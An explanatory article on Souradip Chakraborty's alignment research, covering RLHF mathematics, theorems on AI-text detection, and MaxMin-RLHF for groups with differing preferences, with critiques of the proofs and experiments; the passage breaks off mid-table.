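# Souradip Chakraborty's MaxMin-RLHF and aligning models with diverse preferences

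## Chakraborty's career, preference training, and detecting AI text (to 2023)

Souradip Chakraborty is a computer scientist who works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want them to. He is best known for MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method for training a language model on the preferences of people who disagree.

Chakraborty studied electronics and instrumentation engineering at Jadavpur University until 2014, worked as an engineer for two years, and finished first in his master's class at the Indian Statistical Institute in Bangalore in 2018. From 2018 to 2021 he was a data scientist at Walmart Labs, working on search, recommendation and image recognition, according to his curriculum vitae from about 2023. In autumn 2021 he began a doctorate at the University of Maryland under Furong Huang and Dinesh Manocha. Much of his early work there was on reinforcement learning,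 or training by trial and reward, often for robots. The university scheduled his thesis defence for 15 April 2026. Chakraborty (2026), in *PhD Defense*, divides the thesis into work on training models and work on steering them as they generate text.

### How preference training works

Most of his alignment research starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well on a reward learned from people's choices between responses. The usual procedure has three steps.

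Developers start with a language model that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. They fine-tune it on example answers that people wrote, so that it responds to requests instead of continuing them. The result is the reference model.

Next comes the reward model. The reference model produces two responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Nobody has to put a number on quality, which people do inconsistently. To get numbers out of choices, developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model: the assumption that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. For a prompt x and responses A and B, with r for the reward,

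P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

Suppose the prompt is "What is inflation?" Response A is an explanation that uses a basket of groceries, response B is a textbook definition, and 90% of people choose A. The odds are 9 to 1, so the reward difference is ln 9, or about 2.2. Rewards of 2.2 and 0 fit these choices exactly as well as rewards of 7.2 and 5, because the formula depends only on the difference.

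Developers fit the reward model by minimising a loss over all the recorded choices. Writing σ(z) for 1 / (1 + exp(−z)),

loss = −average of ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

In the inflation example, a reward difference of 0 gives a loss of 0.69. A difference of 2.2 lowers the loss to 0.33, the minimum possible. A difference of 5 raises it again to 0.51, because the one choice in ten that went to B then adds a large loss.

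The last step trains the language model itself. In this role it goes by the name of policy: a rule that assigns probabilities to responses. Writing π for the policy and π₀ for the reference model, developers look for the policy that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where y is a response that the policy produces. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. The KL penalty, weighted by β, grows as the policy's probabilities move away from the reference model's. It is there because the reward model is trustworthy only for text resembling what people compared. Without a penalty, the policy can drift towards strange responses that happen to score well.

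This objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the total is 1. If the reference model is equally likely to give A or B, the best policy favours A by 9 to 1 when β = 1, by 81 to 1 when β = 0.5, and by 3 to 1 when β = 2.

### Total variation distance and the case against detection

Preference training therefore moves a model's output some distance from the text it first learned to imitate. How far machine text lies from human text, and whether anyone can tell them apart, was the subject of a paper that brought Chakraborty press coverage in 2023. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, work with total variation distance, a measure from 0 to 1 of how far apart two probability distributions are. His later theorem on diverse preferences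 uses the same measure. If m(s) is the probability that a machine writes text s, and h(s) the probability that a human does, then

TV(m, h) = ½ · sum over all texts of |m(s) − h(s)|

In a toy world with three possible texts, the machine writes them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and humans write them 40%, 30% and 30% of the time. The absolute differences are 0.1, 0 and 0.1, so the total variation (TV) distance, which is half their sum, is 0.1. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) explains that when both sources are equally likely beforehand, even the best possible detector errs with probability ½(1 − TV). Here that is 45%, barely better than tossing a coin. The error falls to zero only when the distance is 1, which means that no text could come from both sources.

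In March 2023 another group in the same department had used this measure to argue that efforts to detect AI text reliably are bound to fail. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) showed experimentally that repeated paraphrasing defeats many detectors, then proved a limit on how well any detector can perform, as measured by AUROC. This is the area under a curve that plots the share of AI texts flagged against the share of human texts wrongly flagged, as the detector's threshold changes. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

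The proof is short. Whatever set of texts a detector flags, the machine's probability of landing in that set exceeds the human's by at most the total variation distance. The true positive rate is therefore at most the false positive rate plus TV, and it can never pass 1. The area under that ceiling gives

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

At a distance of 0.1, the best possible score is about 0.6. A university that wanted to catch 90% of AI essays while accusing at most 1% of honest students would need a distance of at least 0.89.

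The inequality holds for any two distributions, but it implies that detection will fail only if better models come closer to human writing. Sadasivan and colleagues offer two experiments as evidence that they do. In the first, larger neural networks reproduced an artificial three-token language more closely than smaller ones. In the second, which compared four sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, the larger models had a smaller estimated distance from human web text. To make the second estimate feasible, they sorted all tokens into five classes and compared sequences of classes. Merging tokens can reduce a distance but never increase it, so the experiment supports a trend within one old family of models and leaves the actual distance unknown.

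Improving a model's writing may not make it more humanlike. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that a model built to help people with moderate English skills may write better than they do, and therefore differently. Preference training can have the same effect because it rewards the responses people choose, whether or not people would have written them.

### The reply: collect more samples

Chakraborty's group accepted the inequality and changed what the detector gets to see. Someone who suspects that a Twitter account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. If all n posts come independently from one source, the relevant distance is the one between whole collections of posts, and it approaches 1 exponentially fast:

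TVₙ = 1 − exp(−n·C + o(n))

Here C is the Chernoff information, which is positive whenever the two distributions differ, and o(n) stands for terms that become negligible compared with n as n grows.

Their proof of how many samples suffice amounts to counting. Let δ be the distance for a single text. Then some set of texts exists that the machine hits more often than humans do, by exactly δ. Say that 30% of human posts and 40% of machine posts fall in it. The detector collects n posts and answers "machine" if more than 35% of them are in the set. One post is almost worthless as evidence. With several hundred, either source rarely ends up on the wrong side of the line, and the chance of its doing so falls exponentially with n. Up to a constant factor, the required number is

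n ≈ (1/δ²) · ln(1 / (1 − target AUROC))

For a target of 0.9, this is about 230 samples at a distance of 0.1 and about 23,000 at a distance of 0.01. Making the distance ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many samples, while raising the target from 0.9 to 0.99 only doubles the number.

These figures are orders of magnitude. The version in the paper's appendix has a 2 in place of the 1 inside the logarithm, which gives 300 and 30,000. Even those numbers are slightly optimistic, because the proof assumes the best detector always reaches the AUROC ceiling. In general, the best detector reaches the ceiling at one threshold and can fall below it at others, so the guaranteed score is only ½ + TVₙ/2. Using this value gives 460 and 46,000, which still scale as 1/δ². Far fewer samples are enough in favourable cases. For example, if a model occasionally produced a phrase that no human uses,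 a few dozen samples could expose it at a distance of 0.1.

### What the experiments measured

For the main tests, Chakraborty and colleagues took 500 passages each from XSum, a collection of news articles, and SQuAD, a collection of Wikipedia paragraphs. They gave GPT-2 the first 50 tokens of each passage and had it continue the text. They then estimated the distance between human and machine text. The AUROC ceiling rose from 58% when they used single words to 97% when they used sequences of up to six words.

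That rise is weaker support than it looks. Six-word sequences seldom recur in so small a sample, so raw counts would show a large distance even between two halves of the human passages. Tests with working detectors avoid this problem. Without further training, OpenAI's two RoBERTa classifiers and the commercial detector ZeroGPT improved from around 50% on short passages to around 90% on long ones, using text from several models including GPT-3.5 Turbo. Paraphrasing the machine text with an open-source tool lowered the larger RoBERTa classifier's performance by about 15%, but it still did better on longer passages.

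Only one experiment varied the number of independent samples, the quantity in the theorem. A simple classifier scored 73% on single passages and 97% on pairs from the same source. This jump is surprisingly large, since a second independent score would raise 73% to only about 81% if the classifier's scores followed bell curves of equal width. Pairing passages also multiplies the training examples, which may explain part of the remaining gain.

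The group added two tests without AI text. The first was telling positive IMDb film reviews from negative ones. The highest possible score using single words was 58.5%, while ordinary classifiers reading whole reviews scored above 80%, and above 70% after the researchers randomly removed sentences. On a fake-news dataset, the ceiling for single words was about 60%, and classifiers reading whole texts scored about 90%. Both results fit the uncontroversial idea that a paragraph carries more evidence than a word.

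### How far the argument reaches

Abdali, Anarfi and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding the AI Pen*, a survey by Microsoft researchers, list the two theorems under the headings of impossibility and possibility. Schnell finds no contradiction between them, and this seems right. Sadasivan's group studied what happens to detection as the distance between human and AI text shrinks, while Chakraborty's group studied how much more samples can help when some distance remains. In practice, they disagree about which situation a given user is in. A platform looking for bots has many posts per account, but a teacher with one essay has a single sample. Chakraborty's result offers the teacher little help unless the essay's sentences can be treated as independent samples.

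A longer text never makes the best possible detector less accurate, but Schnell notes that length alone does not guarantee that its error approaches zero, because the added paragraphs might contain nothing that distinguishes the sources. Chakraborty's group extended their theorem to dependent samples, using a number ρ for how strongly each sentence follows the average of earlier ones on its topic. For a text on a single topic, however, the proof works only if ρ is below roughly half of the distance δ. When δ is 0.1, ρ must be under 0.05, which is a demanding condition for sentences in one coherent essay.

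The theorem also assumes that all the samples come from the same source. Suppose an account holder posts machine text one time in ten and writes the rest. The distance between this mixture and purely human posting is a tenth of the distance between machine and human text, so 0.1 becomes 0.01, and the number of posts needed for detection rises from hundreds to tens of thousands.

A harder problem is that the optimal detector requires exact knowledge of the distributions of both human and machine text. Schnell argues that no single distribution of human writing exists, and cites a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays. The rate fell to 11.6% after ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary. Collecting more samples does not fix this problem. If a student's ordinary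 prose is closer to the detector's model of machine text than to its model of human text, ten essays will produce a more confident false accusation than one. Detectors built for a narrow setting can do much better. Schnell also describes work on Graduate Record Examination essays that reported near-perfect separation of human and machine text and no sign of bias against non-native writers.

Model developers could instead increase the distance by watermarking, which means adjusting the model's word choices to form a hidden statistical pattern. Chakraborty and colleagues recommend this because a larger distance δ reduces the number of samples needed. But watermarking requires developers to cooperate, and attackers may be able to remove the pattern. Abdali and colleagues recount a proof by Zhang and colleagues that an attacker can remove any watermark without reducing the text's quality, provided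 the attacker can judge quality and make random edits that often preserve that quality.

### Detection in 2026

The detection paper, *Position* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2024), appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Two years later, the results for single documents look much as Sadasivan's group would have expected. *ARB* (2026) cites tests by Mady and colleagues in which detectors that were close to perfect on unaltered ChatGPT answers lost 12 to 13 points of accuracy once the answers were translated, summarized or paraphrased. Nobody in that test was trying to evade detection, and the losses are far greater when someone is. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that the detectors Pangram and GPTZero each missed more than 96% of AI rewrites treated with a commercial "humanizer", a program that rewrites AI text to pass as human. *Why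 AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) describes detectors that approach the best benchmark results but fail on unfamiliar domains and models, apparently because they had learned the stylistic quirks of a dataset.

Mixed authorship is now perhaps the more common difficulty. When people wrote abstracts and a language model lightly edited them, Pangram flagged 64 to 80% and GPTZero 38 to 49%, according to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. Whether those flags are mistakes depends on what counts as AI text. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) finds that most published definitions are broad enough to cover paraphrase and translation, while many detectors are trained on a much narrower range of examples. Both 2023 theorems assume two fixed distributions, one of human text and one of machine text. If a student drafts an essay, a model reworks it and the student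 revises it again, someone has to decide whether it counts as human or machine text before either theorem applies.

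## The argument that one reward model cannot serve every group (2024)

Standard preference training gives each response one score, as if all annotators wanted the same thing. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) argue that a model trained this way will neglect groups with unusual preferences. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) had already described a toy case in which two annotators have strong but opposing preferences, and a model trained on their combined choices fails to concentrate on what either of them likes. Chakraborty and his colleagues set out to prove how much a group must lose, given how far its preferences are from everyone else's.

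### Pooling the choices

Take the prompt "What is inflation?" again, with an explanation that uses groceries (A) and a textbook definition (B). Suppose that 80% of annotators choose A with probability 0.9. The other 20%, perhaps economics students, choose A with probability 0.1. The training data contain no record of who belongs to which group, so A simply wins this often:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

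The pooled figure of 0.74 corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.74/0.26), or about +1.05. The majority's choices alone would give +2.2, and the minority's alone −2.2. Developers would get the same reward model from a population in which everybody mildly preferred A. Collecting more choices from the same population does not help, since the pooled figure stays at 0.74. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, therefore treats disagreement between annotators as a source of bias in the estimated reward.

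If β is 1 and the reference model produces A and B equally often, the policy trained on the pooled reward produces A 74% of the time. The majority's ideal policy would produce A 90% of the time, and the minority's would produce it 10% of the time.

### How far the shared reward lies from each group's own

The first result in the paper, Lemma 1, concerns the reward model. It assumes a linear reward, r(x, y) = φ · ψ(x, y), where ψ is a list of numbers describing the prompt and response, and φ is the list of weights that training learns. Write φ* for the weights learned from everyone and φᵤ for those that fit group u alone. Then

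‖φ* − φᵤ‖ ≥ ε(1 − η) / 4D

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights. On the right, η is the group's share of the data, D is an upper limit on the length of ψ, and ε measures how distinctive the group is. ε equals the total variation distance between the preferences of group u and those of an opposing group j, minus the largest distance between j and any group other than u. With only two groups there is nothing to subtract, so ε is the distance between them, here 0.8. If D = 1, the mismatch is at least 0.8 × 0.8 / 4 = 0.16 for the minority and 0.8 × 0.2 / 4 = 0.04 for the majority.

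The proof has two steps. First, the pooled probability of 0.74 is 0.64 away from the minority's 0.1 and 0.16 away from the majority's 0.9, and both gaps equal ε(1 − η). Second, changing the weights by one unit can change a Bradley–Terry probability by at most 4D, so a large difference in probability requires a large difference in weights. This limit is much higher than necessary. The slope of the Bradley–Terry curve never exceeds 1/4, which lowers the limit to D/2 and makes the bounds eight times larger, 1.28 and 0.32.

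The lemma becomes less informative with more groups. If two small groups share the same unusual preferences, ε is 0 for both, so the bound for each is 0 however badly the shared model represents their preferences. The proof also defines the "minority" as the group with the most distinctive preferences, whatever its size.

An earlier version of the lemma was wrong. Its bound used the average distance between group u and all the groups, and the proof left out the absolute values in the definition of total variation distance. Rui Yang and Han Zhao found the error, and Chakraborty and colleagues thank them in the final paper. For example, if three equal groups choose A with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the pooled probability is 0.5. This matches the middle group's probability, so that group's mismatch is zero, but the old bound gave it a positive mismatch.

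The corrected proof still makes the questionable assumption that one Bradley–Terry model can reproduce the weighted average of the groups' preferences. It always can for a single pair of responses, but it usually cannot for three, because the model requires the odds of A beating C to equal the odds of A beating B multiplied by the odds of B beating C. If the majority prefers B to C as strongly as it prefers A to B, and the minority has the reverse order, then in the pooled data A beats B 74% of the time and B beats C 74% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model would therefore have A beating C 89% of the time, but the pooled figure is 79%. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, in general, one Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a mixture of them.

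The exact bound in Lemma 1 is therefore guaranteed only where a single model can fit the pooled data. With two groups, the qualitative conclusion holds even where it can't. If the shared weights were already ideal for the minority, the minority's choices would not change them during training, but the majority's would, so the weights would move away from that ideal.

### From a mismatched reward to a worse policy

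Theorem 1 extends the argument to the policy. Let Fᵤ(π) be the objective for group u: the average reward under the group's own reward function, minus the KL penalty. The alignment gap is what the group loses by getting the shared policy π instead of its own best policy πᵤ:

gap = Fᵤ(πᵤ) − Fᵤ(π)

The theorem gives a lower bound on this gap that is proportional to ε(1 − η). The proof in the appendix has errors at almost every step, some easier to repair than others.

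The argument starts with the curvature that the KL penalty gives the objective. Moving from the optimal policy to another policy lowers the objective by at least a constant times the squared distance between them. Chakraborty and colleagues set this constant to ½, but it should be β/2 because the penalty has weight β.

The proof then converts differences in probability into differences in log-probability, which requires every response to have a probability of at least c. This conversion should introduce a factor of c², but the proof has only c. Either factor makes the lower limit practically zero for a language model, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the least likely 20-token response has a probability of at most about 10⁻⁹⁴.

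The third step uses the exact solution for the best policy, written in logarithms:

ln π(y|x) = ln π₀(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − ln Z(x)

Here Z is the rescaling factor. Subtracting one policy's equation from another's should leave the difference in rewards, divided by β, and a difference between two ln Z terms. The proof drops the ln Z terms. Adding 5 points to every reward, for example, leaves the best policy unchanged, so the true gap is zero, but without the ln Z terms the extra 5 points look like a loss. Requiring every reward function to average zero over the responses to each prompt would fix this step.

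Finally, the proof bounds the squared difference in rewards from below by λ‖φ* − φᵤ‖², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the features ψ, and then substitutes the bound from Lemma 1. That lemma bounds the unsquared distance ‖φ* − φᵤ‖, so its bound should be squared too. The printed theorem omits the square, which makes it stronger than the derivation allows. For the minority in the example, ε(1 − η) is 0.64 and its square is 0.41.

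None of this machinery is necessary. Substituting the exact solution into the objective gives Fᵤ(π) = β ln Zᵤ − β KL(π ‖ πᵤ). The first term is the highest value the group can reach, so

gap = β · KL(π ‖ πᵤ)

This is an equality, and it holds without assuming linear rewards or a minimum probability. In the inflation example with β = 1, the minority loses 1.16 under the pooled policy and the majority loses 0.10. Each group would lose 0.51 under the untrained reference model, which gives each response half the time, so preference training here leaves the minority worse off than no training.

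### What "impossibility" means

In their abstract, Chakraborty and colleagues call the theorem "an impossibility result of alignment with single reward RLHF". The equality shows a simpler and broader limit. The KL divergence is zero only when two policies are identical, so no single policy can be optimal for two groups whose best policies differ. This applies to any shared model, however it is trained, including one trained with the MaxMin method the paper proposes. Pooling the rewards affects how the loss is divided between the groups but does not create the conflict.

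"Impossible" also covers cases where two groups differ so slightly that the gap is positive but nobody would notice it. The loss matters more for someone whose tastes are unusual in several ways. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that a user in the minority on formality, detail and communication style gets a model that is wrong on all three. It proposes personalisation, which avoids the limit by giving different people different policies.

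### The experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the argument on GPT-2, which they fine-tuned on IMDb film reviews. They created two artificial groups: a majority, with 80% of the preference data, that wanted positive reviews, as judged by a sentiment classifier, and a minority that wanted short ones. They trained one reward model on the combined data and used it to optimise GPT-2 with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The resulting model wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted.

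The two groups' preferences are largely compatible. The majority hardly cares about length and the minority hardly cares about sentiment, so a short, glowing review would please both. The experiment is evidence that pooling preferences can give a minority's wishes too little weight even when satisfying them would hardly make the majority worse off.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated the annotators. One group preferred answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, and another preferred answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. Other pairs of groups differed over whether answers should be concise or very informative, and friendly or unfriendly. A model following a one-line instruction is presumably much more consistent than a real social group, so the experiment can show how pooling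 works but not how much real groups lose from it.

To see what happens to the reward model itself, the researchers varied the ratio of majority to minority data and measured how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices:

| Majority : minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
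| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

The minority's accuracy falls 22 points when the groups go from equal size to 2:1, and only 7 more when the ratio reaches 10:1. The majority's accuracy rises about 5 points from 1:1 to 10:1. The last column, labeled "total", weights the two groups equally. If they were weighted by size, accuracy would be 0.69 at both 1:1 and 10:1, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss the minority's decline.

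With the equal split, the reward model's accuracies for the two groups add up to 1.37. They would add up to 1 if the groups had judged the same pairs and always disagreed. So either the groups agreed on many answers or they judged different pairs, and in both cases one reward model could serve them fairly well as long as the groups were equal in size.

In a small study from August 2026, *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues report that pooling preferences reduced accuracy even though the groups were the same size. They simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20, who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. A reward model trained on all the choices predicted 46.9% of them correctly, with 56.2%, 41.2% and 40.3% for the three groups. Separate reward models for three automatically discovered clusters raised the overall figure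 to 67.9%. The researchers blame the dominance of a majority, but no group was a majority. The test set was also only a quarter of 971 comparisons, or about 240, so 46.9% is within the range that coin tosses would produce. The improvement from separate models is too large to dismiss as chance, although the researchers never trained a policy on them.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) provides evidence from human annotators. It uses an Anthropic dataset in which half the comparisons reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness, and tests reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7% of cases. Training on both halves raised this to 25.1%. The disagreement is between two sets of instructions instead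 of two social groups, but the problem is the same because the reward model's input doesn't identify which standard the annotator applied.

### Pooled training as a voting rule

Siththaranjan and colleagues also worked out which responses pooled training favours. If developers compare all pairs of responses equally often, the learned rewards rank the responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats another one. In elections, the Borda count gives candidates points according to their rank on each ballot. The rewards follow this order because, at the loss's minimum, each response's predicted share of wins equals its actual share, so a response that wins more often must have a higher reward.

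A Borda winner need not be the majority's favourite. An and Du (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that the Borda rule can fail to select an option that beats every other one head-to-head. Suppose three annotators rank three responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival by three votes to two, so it averages 60% of the vote. B gets only 40% against A but 100% against C, so it averages 70% and wins. B is the minority's first choice and A is its last, so pooling helps the minority here. The neglect that Chakraborty's group describes is therefore not an inevitable result of pooling, though it is a common one.

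Pooled training can also favour a compromise that nobody likes much. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one group loves long summaries, a second loves short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium length. Long and short summaries have the higher average reward, but pooled training favours the medium ones, which win only about 50.3% of their comparisons.

The Borda count also depends on which responses developers compare, and collecting more data does not remove this dependence. In another example from the same paper, raising one response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. Shirali and colleagues found a similar effect when they used a Pew survey of 5,101 people about buying electric vehicles to estimate the rewards of three political groups. Shifting the distribution of sampled alternatives by a total variation distance of 0.2 changed the Borda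 winner.

### The case for averaging

A 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi offers a respectable argument for adding up everyone's preferences even if some people lose. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) and Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, both rely on it. If individuals and society both follow the standard rules for rational choice under uncertainty, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. If society also treats people symmetrically, the weights are equal.

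Pooled training gives a different value from this sum. In the inflation example, the average reward difference is 0.8 × 2.2 − 0.2 × 2.2, or 1.32, while the pooled model learns 1.05. Both values rank the responses in the same order. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the rankings will match whenever people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same reasonably ordinary distribution for every response. Disagreement then behaves like noise, which is the best case for standard practice.

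Their counterexample is an AI adviser for college applicants, most of whom come from rich families. Mentioning the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, slightly annoys the rich majority and greatly helps the poor minority. If 80% of users lose 1 point and 20% gain 10, the average gain is 1.2, but training on pooled preferences teaches the model to leave the grant out because most users prefer that. But the researchers warn that a rule more sensitive to strong preferences could be dangerous if it catered to the people with the most extreme preferences.

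Developers cannot switch to the true average, because anonymous comparisons do not contain enough information to recover it. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much average utility this can lose. They let utilities range from 0 to 1 and assumed that each user follows a Bradley–Terry model in which utility differences are multiplied by a number s. When s is large and each user supplies one comparison, any method will achieve only about 2/s of the best possible average utility on some population, or 20% for s = 10. Standard RLHF can achieve about half that share even without a KL constraint, and with one its share can shrink exponentially as s grows. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no rival beats in head-to-head comparisons, guarantees about 2/s with or without the constraint. These are worst cases, but they give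 even a developer who cares only about the average a reason to worry about pooling.

Shirali and colleagues add an argument for using the average rather than protecting the worst-off group. Adding 5 points to all of one group's rewards changes neither that group's choices nor which response has the highest average. But it can change which group counts as worst off, and so which response a rule protecting that group would select. Averaging also relies on a convention, since a group that chooses more consistently gets larger reward differences and therefore more influence. Still, anyone who wants to train a model for the worst-served group has to choose a zero point for each group, because the comparisons do not determine one.

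## MaxMin-RLHF: training for the worst-served group (2024–2026)

No single model can be ideal for two groups that want different things, so anyone who trains one has to decide how to divide the loss. Chakraborty and colleagues use the egalitarian rule, which they take from the economist Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*: choose the option that makes the worst-off as well off as possible. Their MaxMin objective applies the rule to groups. It looks for the policy π that maximises

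(lowest group average of rᵤ(x, y)) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where rᵤ is the reward function of group u. The KL penalty is the same for every group, so it has no effect on which group counts as worst off.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and 80% of users belong to the majority:

| Response | Majority's reward | Minority's reward | 80/20 average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
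| B | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If we ignore the KL penalty, averaging picks A and MaxMin picks C. A policy can also mix responses, but giving A and B half the time each is worth only 0.5 to each group. If C were worth 0.4 to both groups, that even mix of A and B would be the MaxMin policy.

Some disagreements have no response like C. In the inflation example, the groups want opposite things. If β is 1 and each group's less preferred response has a reward of 0, the MaxMin policy is the reference model, which gives each explanation half the time. Compared with pooled training, the minority's alignment gap falls from 1.16 to 0.51, while the majority's rises from 0.10 to 0.51. The average gap, weighted by group size, rises from 0.31 to 0.51.

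MaxMin can greatly reduce the majority's reward for a very small gain to the minority. If one option gives the majority a reward of 1 and the minority 0.50, and another gives both groups 0.51, MaxMin selects the second, which lowers the majority's reward by 0.49 and raises the minority's by 0.01. The method also doesn't protect someone who is badly served within a well-served group, because it only uses group averages.

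### Finding the groups

The method needs a reward model for each group, and developers rarely know who belongs to which. Chakraborty and colleagues use a version of expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard way of fitting a model when some of the relevant facts are hidden. The developer picks the number of groups and starts with that many reward models. Then two steps alternate:

1. For each annotator, multiply together the probabilities that a reward model gives to all of that person's choices. Assign the annotator to the model with the highest product.
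2. Refit each reward model on the choices of the annotators assigned to it.

The procedure ends when the assignments stop changing. It needs several choices from each annotator. If one model gives an annotator's typical choice a probability of 0.7 and another gives it 0.5, a single choice favours the first model by 1.4 to 1, but ten choices favour it by 29 to 1. The data must therefore record which annotator made each choice, which is not necessary for the pooled datasets of standard RLHF.

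The number of groups also matters. If there are too few, people who disagree share a reward model, and the pooling problem returns within the group. If there are too many, each reward model has little data, and a handful of eccentric annotators can become the worst-off group that the language model is trained to please. EM can also settle on a poor grouping if the initial reward models are bad.

### Training for whoever is worst off

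The second algorithm trains the policy in rounds. Each round, it estimates every group's average reward under the current policy, finds the group with the lowest, and makes one PPO update to increase that group's reward minus the KL penalty.

If a policy nearly always gives A, the minority is worst off, so the update makes B and C more likely. If B becomes too common, the majority becomes worst off, and the next update makes A and C more likely. Updates for either group tend to raise the probability of C, so the policy drifts towards it. Everyone gets the same model, so nobody has to know a user's group after training.

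### What the experiments found

In the film-review task, the majority wanted positive reviews and the minority wanted short ones. GPT-2 trained with MaxMin wrote reviews that were short and positive. The researchers also used MaxMin to train a simulated delivery vehicle in a grid, and it took a route that served two groups.

The main test used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. Each pair of opposing groups had 60 simulated users for training, 30 per group. After the fourth round of EM, every user was in the right group. The task was easy because each user followed one of two contrasting instructions and the researchers had set the number of groups to two.

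To test the policies, the researchers had GPT-4 compare each one's answers to 50 prompts with those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each policy won by each group's standards. The last two columns are for policies trained on a single reward, one with groups of equal size and the other with ten users from the first group for every one from the second.

| Group's preference | MaxMin | Single reward, 1:1 | Single reward, 10:1 |
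|---|---|---|---|
| A child could understand it | 57.5 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| Only a PhD student could | 60.0 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Concise | 54.5 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
| Very informative | 56.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| Friendly | 57.8 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| Unfriendly | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

MaxMin does about as well as the 10:1 models for the majority and 10 to 15 points better for the minority. But the MaxMin models seem to have been trained on balanced data, so they differ from the 10:1 models in data as well as method. The 1:1 models are the fairer baseline, and MaxMin's advantage over them averages 2.9 points.

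With 50 prompts, each judged once, the standard error is about 7 points for a win rate and about 10 for the difference between two models. Even averaged over all six rows, MaxMin's advantage over the 1:1 models is smaller than its standard error of roughly 4 points. For the minority group, MaxMin's advantage over the 10:1 models averages 11.8 points, about twice its standard error. So there is moderate evidence that MaxMin with balanced data beats a single reward with skewed data, but very little that it beats a single reward when both have balanced data.

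The win rates for the child and the PhD student add up to 117.5%. If the two groups had exactly opposite tastes and judged the same answers, the total would be 100%. GPT-4 may have rewarded general quality under both instructions. Alternatively, the model being tested may have been told which group it was writing for. The appendix leaves this open because its instructions begin "Generate/Choose a response". In that case the test would be easier than serving both groups with one answer.

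### Small minorities and shared features

MaxMin also has a weakness that tests with equal-sized groups don't show. It learns each group's reward from that group's choices alone, so a small group gets an unreliable reward model, and training hard on an unreliable reward may not help the people it is meant to represent. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. Under MaxMin, the two groups reached rough parity only once the minority share was about 20%. This threshold comes from one small experiment, and the number of choices presumably matters more than the share, since 1% of a million comparisons is still 10,000.

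Their remedy rests on the idea that groups often care about the same things to different degrees. SharedRep-RLHF learns a set of K features from everybody's choices, then a set of weights for each group:

rᵤ(x, y) = φ(x, y) · B wᵤ

Here φ is the list of numbers that a frozen language model produces for the prompt and response, the matrix B converts that list into the K shared features, and wᵤ holds the group's weights, which are non-negative and add up to 1. If the features were brevity and cheerfulness, the minority's own choices would be needed only to estimate how much it cares about one relative to the other. The policy then trains on the MaxMin objective, with a penalty for uncertainty about the rewards.

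Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on two main tasks. In the film-review task, the majority now cared only about brevity, while the minority's score was 70% positive sentiment and 30% brevity. In the other task, which used school maths problems, the majority wanted short answers and the minority wanted answers that proceed by guiding questions. Correctness made up 20% of each group's score. The table gives the minority's average score.

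| Minority share | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Maths: MaxMin | Maths: SharedRep |
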